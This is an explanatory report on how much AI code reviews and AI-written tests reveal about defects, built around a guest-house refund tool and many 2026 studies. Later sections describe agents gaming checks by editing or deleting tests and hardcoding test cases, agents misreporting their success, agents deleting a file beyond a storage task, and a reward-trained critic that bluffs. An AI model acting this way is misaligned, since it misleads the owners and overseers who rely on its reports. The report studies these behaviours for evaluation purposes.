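Rewarding the models much more for finding bugs caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two models flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but they also flagged 55% and 48% of the correct ones. These false alarms earned no reward, because no input can break a correct program. They happened because training a model to answer "buggy" on faulty programs also made it more likely to give that answer on others. At a ratio of 2, the false alarm rates were 21% and 22%, close to their levels before training. These figures come from single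 runs with small models, on short functions with one altered line or symbol, so the best ratio for a larger critic may be quite different.

A critic that has learned to bluff may still contain the information it no longer reports. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task as a stand-in for code. After the model had stopped giving the honest answer, a simple classifier reading its internal activity could still distinguish the two kinds of problem almost perfectly. Saunders and colleagues had suspected a milder form of this in their summary critics, which were better at judging that an answer was flawed than at pointing out the flaw.

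## How much do AI code reviewers catch, and what does a clean review mean?

OpenAI and Anthropic now use critics far more capable than CriticGPT to check nearly every change their engineers make, and they offer these critics to other companies. If the guest-house owner had such a reviewer check her refund tool, it might return a few comments or none. How much an empty review should reassure her depends on how many defects the reviewer catches and how often it objects to correct code.

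### From a changed line to a comment

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that starts work whenever a programmer proposes a change. Several AI agents look for bugs at the same time, check the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The programmer gets one overview comment, plus a comment at the location of each bug found. Larger and more complex changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

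On the refund tool, a reviewer of this kind might start with the two lines that calculate the refund, then search the project for the code that sets `days_left`. It would compare both with the owner's request and find that a guest who cancels exactly 7 days ahead may get too little. To check, it could run the code with the number 7 for a guest who paid 200, then report a bug if the refund is 100 but not if it is 200.

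AI reviewers read code much more than they run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports what ten models did while reviewing real changes. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. Running code sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the program on some of them. It found that the program could identify the video on only two of the nine livestream pages tested, a bug that other models missed.

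### Which suspicions reach the programmer

A reviewer usually has more suspicions than anyone wants to read. Written as a formula, the rule that Trębacz and colleagues use to choose among them is:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P stands for probability, and "cost saved" is the trouble the bug would have caused. Somebody has to check the comment whether it is right or wrong, so the formula subtracts the effort of checking in full. A wrong comment can do further damage, for example by prompting a needless edit.

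As an invented example, suppose a bug would take two hours to sort out later, a false alarm does 20 minutes' worth of damage, and an engineer needs 10 minutes to check a comment. A comment with a 40% chance of being right is then worth 0.4 × 120 − 10 − 0.6 × 20 = 26 minutes to the engineer. The guest-house owner would have to hire somebody to check it, which costs her the equivalent of an hour, so the same comment is worth −24 minutes to her. With these figures, the engineer should see every comment that is at least 21% likely to be right, but the owner should see only those above 57%.

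A reviewer that applied the formula on the owner's behalf would therefore tell her less than it tells an engineer. That makes sense for each comment on its own, but the formula assigns no value to the information an empty review gives. An engineer who gets no comments can still read the code, but the owner can't, so the empty review may be the main evidence she has. The more certain a reviewer has to be before it comments, the more often it will return an empty review despite having a correct suspicion.

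When OpenAI trains models to write code, by contrast, it prefers automated checks that catch as much as possible, even if they are oversensitive, because nobody has to read the warnings. Users of the finished reviewer can also use written instructions to set how much it reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many as possible.

### What the companies' own figures measure

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that its cloud coding agent wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes that people wrote. An edit suggests that the author found the comment useful, though authors can act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. These figures don't show whether the 64% of AI-written changes that drew no comment were correct.

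There is some evidence that AI-written code is harder for this reviewer to check. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs it found with different amounts of computation. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code, and reducing its computation hurt its results more on AI-written code.

Since Anthropic began using its AI code reviewer, the share of changes that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reports issues on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, but on only 31% of those under 50 lines. It once flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login check of a live service, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but Anthropic still leaves the approval of changes to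 people.

A reviewer can make few wrong comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 real changes, each with one known defect. Three language models judged the comments and rated 78% of those by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. An engineer could reasonably be happy with that reviewer, but an owner who took a clean review to mean the code had no defects would be badly misled. The best systems found about a third of the defects. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

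### CrossAudit: a reviewer tested on correct and faulty programs

The owner needs both the recall and the false alarm rate of the same reviewer to judge a clean review. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports both for CrossAudit, a system that requires the reviewer to come from a different company than the model that wrote the code. An AI agent, Claude, designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction.

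The programs were solutions to short Python exercises. A typical exercise had a 41-word description and needed about six lines of code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the solutions from each description and some of the tests. Sixty solutions failed those visible tests and were discarded. Of the rest, 910 passed a larger, hidden set of tests and 110 failed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then reviewed all 110 defective programs and 150 of the correct ones. It saw the description, the visible tests and the program, but not the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if the reviewer raised at least one objection it graded as serious enough to block the code. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Dong also had the model read each program eight times independently, and counted it as flagged if any reading flagged it. This flagged 30.0% of the defective programs, but also 16.0% of the correct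 ones. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points to the share of defective programs flagged, so further readings would probably have caught more of them.

These figures could understate or overstate how much the reviewer catches. All 110 defective programs had already passed the visible tests, so their defects were harder to find. Of Haiku's 170 wrong solutions, the visible tests caught 60 and the eight readings another 33, or about 55% in total. However, a flag counted as a catch even if the objection had nothing to do with the actual defect. Some of the false alarms may also have been justified. When Dong repeated the readings and checked the objections to 20 supposedly correct programs, two gave a different result from the reference solution on an input that the hidden tests had not tried.

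**A reviewer from the same company.** Dong also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the company that made Haiku. In eight readings it flagged only 4 of the 110 defective programs, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33. This comparison can't show that models go easy on code from their own company, because Sonnet flagged less of everything, including only 3.3% of the correct programs. CrossAudit also ran Sonnet at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so its later readings could add very little. The gap in recall was about 10 points after one reading and 26 after eight.

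The ranking reversed when Dong counted objections of any severity. Sonnet then flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and GPT-5.6 Terra 34.5%, although Sonnet also flagged more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). Sonnet raised many objections but rarely rated them serious enough to block the code. Other experiments are needed to test whether similar models miss the same errors.

CrossAudit gives its reviewer a set of written rules, to which Dong added a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests do not cover. In a single reading of 56 defective programs, the reviewer then flagged 25 instead of 10. Over eight readings of the full set, recall doubled to 60.9%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16.0% to 36.7%. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher than without the instruction, but this difference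 could be due to chance.

The wording of the task also affected how many programs were flagged. On programs for scientific problems, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 87.7% of the defective ones and 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because it marked programs as defective for not solving the whole problem when they were only supposed to carry out one step. When the task description specified that step as the required work, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

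Dong pooled 20 readings by three models, and none of them flagged 57 of the 110 defective exercise programs. Two models reviewed those 57, and both classified 44 as having descriptions that did not settle the right answer. The hidden tests required one particular behavior, but a programmer could not have known which. A reviewer has the same difficulty with the owner's "7 days", which could be counted in dates or in hours.

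This result is less reliable than the recall figures. One of the two raters was the agent that ran the study. An earlier classification attributed most of the same misses to unusual inputs missing from the visible tests. A third model, given a somewhat different question, attributed 38 of the 57 to an unclear description.

Dong then tested whether a clearer description would help. For 32 of the missed programs, a model added one rule to the description, and a reviewer read the unchanged code again. The reviewer had explained none of the failures with the original descriptions, but it explained nine with the added rule. The model had to guess the rules, and in the other 23 cases its guess contradicted the hidden tests. The nine came from only five exercises, so the result could still be a coincidence. If it holds up, the owner has an advantage over the model, because she can decide how to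 count the days and write it down before asking for a review.

### How far a clean review lowers the risk

Suppose 1,000 owners commission a program and 200 of the programs are defective. A reviewer with CrossAudit's 30% recall and 16% false alarm rate flags 60 of the defective programs and 128 of the correct ones, 188 in total. The other 812 come back clean, but 140 of those are defective. A clean review therefore lowers the probability that a program is defective from 20% to about 17%. A flag raises it to 32%, so a flagged program is still more likely to be correct than defective.

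The calculation is quick to repeat with other numbers if the risk is written as odds:

odds after a clean review = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

A risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.70 / 0.84 gives about 0.21, which is a risk of 17%. The table applies this calculation to four reviewers, the last two of which are invented.

| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Defective among clean programs | Defective among flagged programs |
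|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAudit, eight readings | 30% | 16% | 17% | 32% |
| CrossAudit with the added instruction | 61% | 37% | 13% | 29% |
| Higher recall | 80% | 16% | 6% | 56% |
| Very high recall | 95% | 16% | 1.5% | 60% |

How reassuring a clean review is depends mainly on the reviewer's recall. With the false alarm rate held at 16%, a reviewer needs about 82% recall to bring the risk after a clean review down to 5%, and about 97% to bring it down to 1%. Reducing false alarms would help much less. If CrossAudit never flagged a correct program, the risk would still be 15%. A reviewer tuned for precision can therefore serve an engineer well while its clean reviews give the owner little assurance.

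The risk that remains after a clean review also depends on the starting risk, and 20% is only an assumption. Among the exercise programs that passed the visible tests, about 11% were defective. For those programs, a clean review would have lowered the risk of a defect to about 9%.

An owner whose program was flagged will probably ask the AI to fix it, but 128 of the 188 flagged programs in the 1,000-program example had nothing to fix. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested what happens when agents review and fix changes that are already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of its 25 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did in all 25. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 of its 25 runs and removed the new feature entirely in the other five. When the agents had a separate checking program that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time.

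### A newer reviewer, and the comments under a pass

Newer models do better than CrossAudit's reviewer, and on more realistic code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a framework for building web applications. All 90 had passed the tests in a standard benchmark, but the researchers labeled 55 of them wrong, nearly always because those changes failed a stricter set of tests.

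The best reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, a setting that makes the model do more work before it answers. It rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and only 2 of the 35 correct ones. About one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong by the stricter tests. If this reviewer also accepts such a change, the chance that the change is wrong falls from 16.7% to 8.8%, or about one in eleven.

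Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. A model judged that for 32 of the wrong changes, the original request did not require the behavior that the stricter test checked. The request clearly did require it for only six wrong changes, and Opus 5.5 at high effort caught five of them. Six is too few to give a reliable catch rate, but the pattern agrees with Dong's finding that many missed defects come from gaps in the specification.

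The reviewers' written feedback was often more informative than their verdicts. Across all models and effort settings, they accepted a wrong change 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback described the defect that made the change wrong. The reviewers may have classified the behavior as outside the request, but Shen and colleagues did not establish the reason. Such a review might approve the guest-house owner's refund tool but mention further down that guests who cancel exactly 7 days ahead get half their money back. She would recognize the mistake immediately if she read that far.

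A pass also doesn't show how much effort the reviewer put in. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Each review cost about 4 cents at the low setting and 12 cents at the high one. In some reviews at the lower settings, the model skipped its reasoning step, and it passed the change every time it did so.

### Recall in real software projects

The highest recall on a broad range of real bugs is 71.9%, which Yang, He and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5. They tested it on 1,000 past changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects, and counted a bug as caught if the model named it among its top five comments. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went in and 64.2% of those they had missed.

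Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two large projects inside one company, where reviewers more often needed project knowledge that the changed lines did not show. A guest house's refund tool is far smaller, but it also depends on knowledge that isn't in the code, such as what the owner has promised her guests.

Putting 71.9% into the calculation above would be a mistake. Every change in the collection contained a bug, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. Opus 5 also wrote about six comments per change, so a review that missed the bug would usually have contained comments on other things. An owner could have the AI address all of those comments and still have the bug.

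In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 265 past changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as the Firefox browser. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. The security-review version of OpenAI's tool found 8.3 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities than the ordinary version with the same model, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

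All these reviewers knew which lines had just changed. An owner with a finished application is more likely to ask for a check of all of it, which is a much harder task. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 searched five entire projects and found 21.2% of the 755 bugs that their maintainers had fixed. Only 10.0% of its reports matched one of those bugs, though some of the other reports may have described real bugs that nobody had fixed.

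Descriptions written by the code's author can also mislead a reviewer. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition was wrong, but a comment beside it and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. All the models that Yang, He and colleagues compared on this change accepted the condition as correct. AI coding models routinely describe their work confidently, so this weakness could easily affect vibe-coded software.

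### Can agents replace human review?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents have made human review unnecessary for most changes. He presents no new experiments but cites earlier studies, which found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and are unreliable at finding deep errors in logic. He thinks agents can do that work, enforce standards and explain changes to the team faster and at lower cost.

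Monperrus is especially critical of having AI write code and people approve it. AI can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle mistakes, and a person skimming them will tend to approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. As the AI writes faster, the review queue grows and reviews become more superficial.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Over the same period, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

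The evidence for removing people altogether is weaker. Human reviewers had caught about half the bugs in the collection by Yang, He and colleagues, and Opus 5 caught 71.9%. The human figure reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, so it isn't a fair measure of human skill. Together, people and Opus 5 caught 82.1%, so about 10% of all the bugs were ones that people caught and Opus 5 missed. The researchers conclude that agents should work without human supervision only on narrow changes that can do little harm. Pereira and colleagues also recommend using agents to assist human reviewers rather than to decide which changes go in. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code and Codex raised only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

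Monperrus accepts that a single agent can miss defects and silently approve a change. His main remedy is to use several independent agents and accept a change only if all of them approve it. Dong's pooled readings are a rough test of this. The 20 readings by three models flagged 48.2% of the defective programs, but also 36.0% of the correct ones. In the example with 1,000 programs, 616 would come back clean and about 104 of those would be defective, a risk of 17%, which is the same as with one model and eight readings. A better choice of models might work better, since one of the three gave nearly the same answers every time.

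He also describes agent reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same result. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and no verdict changed, but the results of CrossAudit's main reviewer varied, and its recall nearly tripled with eight readings instead of one.

Unlike the teams Monperrus has in mind, the guest-house owner has no human code review to give up. For her, an agent with 30% recall is better than nobody reading the code, as long as she doesn't take a review with no findings as approval. Monperrus would still have people oversee high-risk changes and any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, and she can fill that role. He presents this as an exception, but if the ratings in Dong's study are right, about three quarters of the defects that 20 readings failed to flag stemmed from unstated requirements.

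## What does it show when AI-written tests pass?

When an AI model writes both a program and the expected answers for its tests, the two can match and still be wrong. "All tests passed" nevertheless sounds more solid than a clean review, because a review is an opinion about the code, while anyone can rerun a test and reproduce its result.

### How a model writes a test suite

A test suite is a set of tests for one program. To write one, a model chooses inputs, predicts the right answer for each, runs the tests and deals with any that fail. For the refund tool, it might choose a guest who paid 200 and cancels 10, 7 or 3 days before arrival. The 7-day case is useful because programmers often make mistakes at the exact limit of a rule.

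Some systems divide this work among several AI agents. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes TestChain, in which one agent designs the inputs and another works out the expected answers, using Python code for the calculations. In CANDOR, agents write, run and repair the tests and check the expected answers against the specification. AugmenTest derives the expected answers from documentation and programmers' comments without seeing the code itself.

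When a test fails, the model can change either the program or the test, and the owner may never learn which. Suppose a test expects a refund of 200 on day 7 and the program returns 100. The model can correct the `>` in the program, or it can treat the test as wrong and change the expected answer to 100. The test passes either way, and the owner gets the same report.

Researchers often filter AI-written tests by running them and discarding some. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 46 applied a remedy for expected answers that the model made up. The most common remedy was to discard tests that don't compile or that fail on behavior known to be correct. This works if someone has a correct program to run the tests on, but the guest-house owner doesn't have one. If the model discards every test that fails on her refund tool, it discards the one that would have exposed the defect.

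### Where the expected answers come from

The oracle problem is the lack of known right answers to test against. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) call it a major bottleneck in automated testing and note that it matters more as non-experts rely on AI-written code they can't check.

Models are much better at choosing test inputs than at predicting the right answers. *Nexus* (2025) examined by hand every wrong test that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote from descriptions of programming exercises. In six of seven collections of exercises, between 80% and 91% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected answer, and the rest had a bad input. In the seventh, none had a bad input.

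*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) measured how often the expected answers in AI-written tests are right. Two small open models proposed inputs and answers for programming tasks, and the researchers compared the answers with the output of programs that count as correct in the benchmark. They counted only inputs for which all those programs gave the same output.

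| Model and tasks | Expected answers that were right | Suites with every test confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, development tasks | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, development tasks | 58.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, external tasks | 27.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, external tasks | 50.1% | 5.1% |

The leading models are far larger and probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages don't apply to them. But even a low error rate adds up over a whole suite. If each expected answer in a suite of 20 tests had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 20 would be right only about 36% of the time.

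A wrong expected answer doesn't necessarily hide a defect. Here are the possible results of the day-7 test, where the right refund is 200:

| | Test expects 200 | Test expects 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool refunds 200 | Pass | Fail (false alarm) |
| Tool refunds 100 | Fail (defect found) | Pass (defect hidden) |

A random mistake in a test's expected answer will usually make the test fail, which prompts someone to investigate. A defect in the program stays hidden only if the test contains the same mistake, as happens when a model copies its expected answers from the faulty code.

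*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) distinguishes between intended behavior, which is what a program should do, and observed behavior, which is what it does now. The paper cites experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues in which models tended to write tests for the observed behavior.

Such tests are still useful for regression testing, which checks that later changes don't break something that used to work. For example, a test that recorded the one-slot limit in Vir and colleagues' conference scheduler would have failed when the AI removed that limit. The owner can benefit in the same way, but only for behavior that was right when the model recorded it.

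To write tests of intended behavior, the model has to take the expected answers from somewhere other than the code. Ma and Eisty gave models business requirements in ordinary language, with no code and no worked examples. The models' answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the programs' actual behavior. Ma and Eisty found no clear link between how ambiguous people rated a requirement and how accurate the answers were, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. A model working from the requirement can still get the answer wrong, for example by misreading "at least".

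A test can also miss a defect because its expected answer is too loose. If a test only checks that the guest on day 7 gets some money back, refunds of 100 and 200 will both pass. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 38 studies reported weak or missing checks of this kind, while 11 reported tests so strict that they rejected correct behavior. Mughal and Bilal note that how often studies report a problem may not match how often it occurs.

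### A suite that passes and keeps the defect

Suppose the model reads the refund tool's code, treats it as correct and writes three tests for a guest who paid 200:

| Days before arrival | Refund under the owner's rule | Refund the tool gives | Refund the test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Passed |
| 7 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Passed |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Passed |

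All three tests pass. If someone later fixes the defect by changing `>` to `>=`, the day-7 test will fail, and an agent instructed to keep all tests passing might then undo the fix.

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts instructions, while branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. In the refund tool, the 10-day test runs the line that gives a full refund, and the other two run the line that gives half. Every line runs and the decision goes both ways, so coverage is 100% by either measure. The 10-day and 3-day tests alone would be enough to reach 100%.

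Tests with full coverage can still miss the defect, because running a line doesn't establish that its result is right. Coverage also can't reveal an omitted step. If the tool never marks a refund as paid, coverage can still be full because the code has no line for that step.

Mutation score is a more demanding measure. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the share of these planted faults that make at least one test fail. Here are four possible faults in the refund tool:

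| Change to the code | Effect on the tests | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| `> 7` becomes `< 7` | 10 days gives 100 instead of 200 | Yes |
| `paid / 2` becomes `paid * 2` | 3 days gives 400 instead of 100 | Yes |
| `> 7` becomes `>= 7` | 7 days gives 200 instead of 100 | Yes |
| `> 7` becomes `> 8` | None | No |

The suite detects three of the four changes, for a mutation score of 75%. One of those three is the change to `>=`, which is the correction the owner needs. Only the day-7 test detects it, so the test that enforces the defect raises the score from 50% to 75%. If the model added a fourth test, a cancellation 8 days ahead with an expected refund of 200, the suite would detect all four changes. It would then have full coverage and a mutation score of 100%, but the program would still underpay guests.

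### Whether these scores predict which bugs a suite finds

The refund suite is invented, so coverage and mutation score might still be useful guides in general. Two well-known studies, mostly of tests written by people, cast doubt on this. They found that much of the apparent benefit of a high score could disappear when researchers compared suites with the same number of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis for AI-written tests.

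The study used 318 functions, which are small units of code, from a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. Each function had a faulty version and a repaired one. Each of eleven models, mostly from 2025, wrote one test suite from each version. Some models did this in two modes, which brought the total to 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite found the bug if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one.

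When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, the scores were useful for comparing models. Models whose suites had higher average branch coverage also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was also 0.86 for mutation score, and 0.62 for statement coverage. These comparisons rest on only 13 data points, one for each model and mode. The number of tests had no clear relationship with the number of bugs found.

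The scores were much less useful for comparing suites by the same model. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew batches of 100 suites from one model's work and checked whether batches with higher scores found more bugs. The correlations were weak for every model, and typically below 0.2 for coverage. A company choosing a model to write its tests could reasonably look at branch coverage. But the owner has one suite from one model, and she can learn little about whether it would find a bug from seeing that its coverage is 95% instead of 85%.

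All of this assumes that the code was correct when the model wrote the tests. When the models worked from the faulty version, coverage was only weakly related to finding the bug, even in comparisons between models. Mutation score doesn't apply here, because it requires a suite that passes before anyone plants a fault. A suite that correctly expects 200 on day 7 fails on the owner's tool from the start, so the researchers would have to remove the tests that expose the bug before they could calculate a score.

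One example in the paper closely resembles the refund suite. A function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if the program stored them in different formats. The faulty version treated them as unequal when the formats differed. Given the repaired version, a model wrote a test that passes only if "abc" in one format equals "abc" in the other. Given the same instructions and the faulty version, the same model wrote a test that passes only if they are unequal.

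Zhao and colleagues gave the models code but no separate statement of what it should do. The owner can supply her sentence about refunds, which may help a model detect the conflict. The paper cites earlier work in which documentation helped models infer the intended behavior of possibly faulty code. The study used one set of instructions and only Java projects, so results may differ with other instructions or languages.

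### When an agent can change the tests or write code to fit them

So far, the model has made an honest mistake about what the program should do. A coding agent may also know the right answer and still get the tests to pass in a way the owner wouldn't accept. Suppose the owner herself supplies three correct expected answers: 200 for 10 days, 200 for 7 days and 100 for 3 days. This program passes all three tests:

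```
if days_left == 10 or days_left == 7: refund = paid
else: refund = paid / 2
```

The sign `==` means "is exactly", so a guest who cancels 30 days ahead gets only half. If the agent can edit the tests, it could also leave the original defect in place and change the expected answer for day 7, or delete that test.

This kind of behavior is called reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, so a model that passes by taking a shortcut becomes more likely to take it again. METR, an independent evaluator cited by the US standards agency NIST, has observed models trying to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often successfully.

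In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems that the agents could easily cheat on by writing code for specific test cases or editing the test files. The researchers tried to catch the cheating with hidden tests, AI judges, and a check for changes to the test files. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. For the program above, though, one hidden test with a guest who cancels 30 days ahead would be enough.

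Agents sometimes misreport test results in everyday work too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table combines some of these results with figures from two news reports on the tracker, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

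| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are averages over 25 scenarios, not rates of tampering with software tests. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover tampering with whatever scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

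Rates differ in other scenarios, such as those in CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest on that benchmark, and 78% for Grok. Both benchmarks suggest that the owner's choice of model matters a great deal, but neither measures how likely an agent is to change the tests for her refund tool.

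Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. A low rate also doesn't protect the owner from unintentional mistakes like the one in the refund suite.

### Test reports that the owner can interpret

The owner doesn't need to read test code to notice that a guest has received the wrong refund, but the report has to give her the case and the result. These are four ways of reporting the same faulty suite:

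| Line in the report | What the owner can tell from it |
|---|---|
| "3 of 3 tests passed" | Nothing about the cases or the expected answers |
| "Coverage: 100%" | Every line ran, with right or wrong results |
| "Refund boundary test: passed" | The model tested some limit, but not what it expected there |
| "A guest who paid 200 cancels 7 days before arrival. The screen shows a refund of 100. Passed." | The expected answer is wrong, because her rule gives 200 |

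The last line describes a user's action and a result the user can see. The owner can compare it with her own policy and repeat it in the tool if she doubts that it happened. She can't do either with a count of passes, whether three tests passed or 300.

A report of this kind can also show her a decision that the model made for her. Suppose one line reads: "A guest due on Saturday at 15:00 cancels the Saturday before at 20:00. The screen shows a refund of 200." She now knows that the tool counts calendar dates, and she can change that if she prefers hours. The three tests in the refund suite won't show this if they feed the number 7 directly into the refund rule, because they then skip the code that works out how many days are left. A test that enters a booking and cancels it, as a guest would, has to run that code too.

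Some security checks can take the same form. Any owner can judge the sentence "Someone enters the right email address and a wrong password. The tool refuses to log them in," and this test would have exposed the missing password check that Deng and colleagues found. But the results won't show her a problem that nobody wrote a test for, and a long list of sensible results may distract her from the missing case. Other properties have no visible result, such as whether the tool stores passwords in a form that a thief could read. She can read a plain description of a test for those, but she can't confirm it by repeating an action and checking the screen.

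## Why do code, tests and reviews from similar models miss the same errors?

When similar models write the code, the tests and the review, all three may contain the same mistake. An owner who sees a clean review and passed tests may think a defect would have had to get past two separate checks, but that is only reassuring if the checks tend to miss different defects.

### What a second check adds

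Suppose a review misses 30% of defects, and a set of tests also misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 30%, and the second check adds nothing. The formula that covers these cases and everything in between is

P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities that each check misses a defect. The correlation *r* is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they coincide completely. The first part of the formula is the probability that both checks miss the defect by chance alone, and the second is the amount that shared weaknesses add. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which 200 of 1,000 owners had a defective program.

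| Correlation between misses | Defects that both checks miss | Defective programs that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 18 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 39 of 200 |
| 1 | 30% | 60 of 200 |

If the correlation between the review's misses and the tests' misses is 0.5, a defect that the review missed has a 65% chance of also getting past the tests. An owner who assumed the misses were independent would expect 30%.

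Two checks can have correlated misses even if neither influences the other, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose each check misses 10% of the easy half of the defects and 50% of the hard half, and the misses are independent within each half. Each check then misses 30% of all defects. Both miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, which gives a correlation of about 0.19. Two human reviewers' misses would also be somewhat correlated for this reason.

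AI models can miss the same errors for other reasons too. A model that writes tests may copy its expected answers from the faulty code, as in the refund suite that expected 100 on day 7. Two models that don't see each other's work may still misread the request in the same way, for instance by counting the 7 days in hours when the owner meant calendar dates. They may also both lack a fact that the request doesn't mention. For example, if a local bylaw requires guest houses to return the tourist tax in full after any cancellation and no model knows this, one may write a tool that keeps half the tax, another may write tests that expect this, and a third may approve the result.

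These causes need different remedies. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests prevents it from copying a mistake, but doesn't give it information about the bylaw.

### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much harm it does to write tests after the code. They used five models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, on three public collections of Python problems. HumanEval+ has 164 short problems, MBPP has 974 basic exercises, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks that often require outside software libraries.

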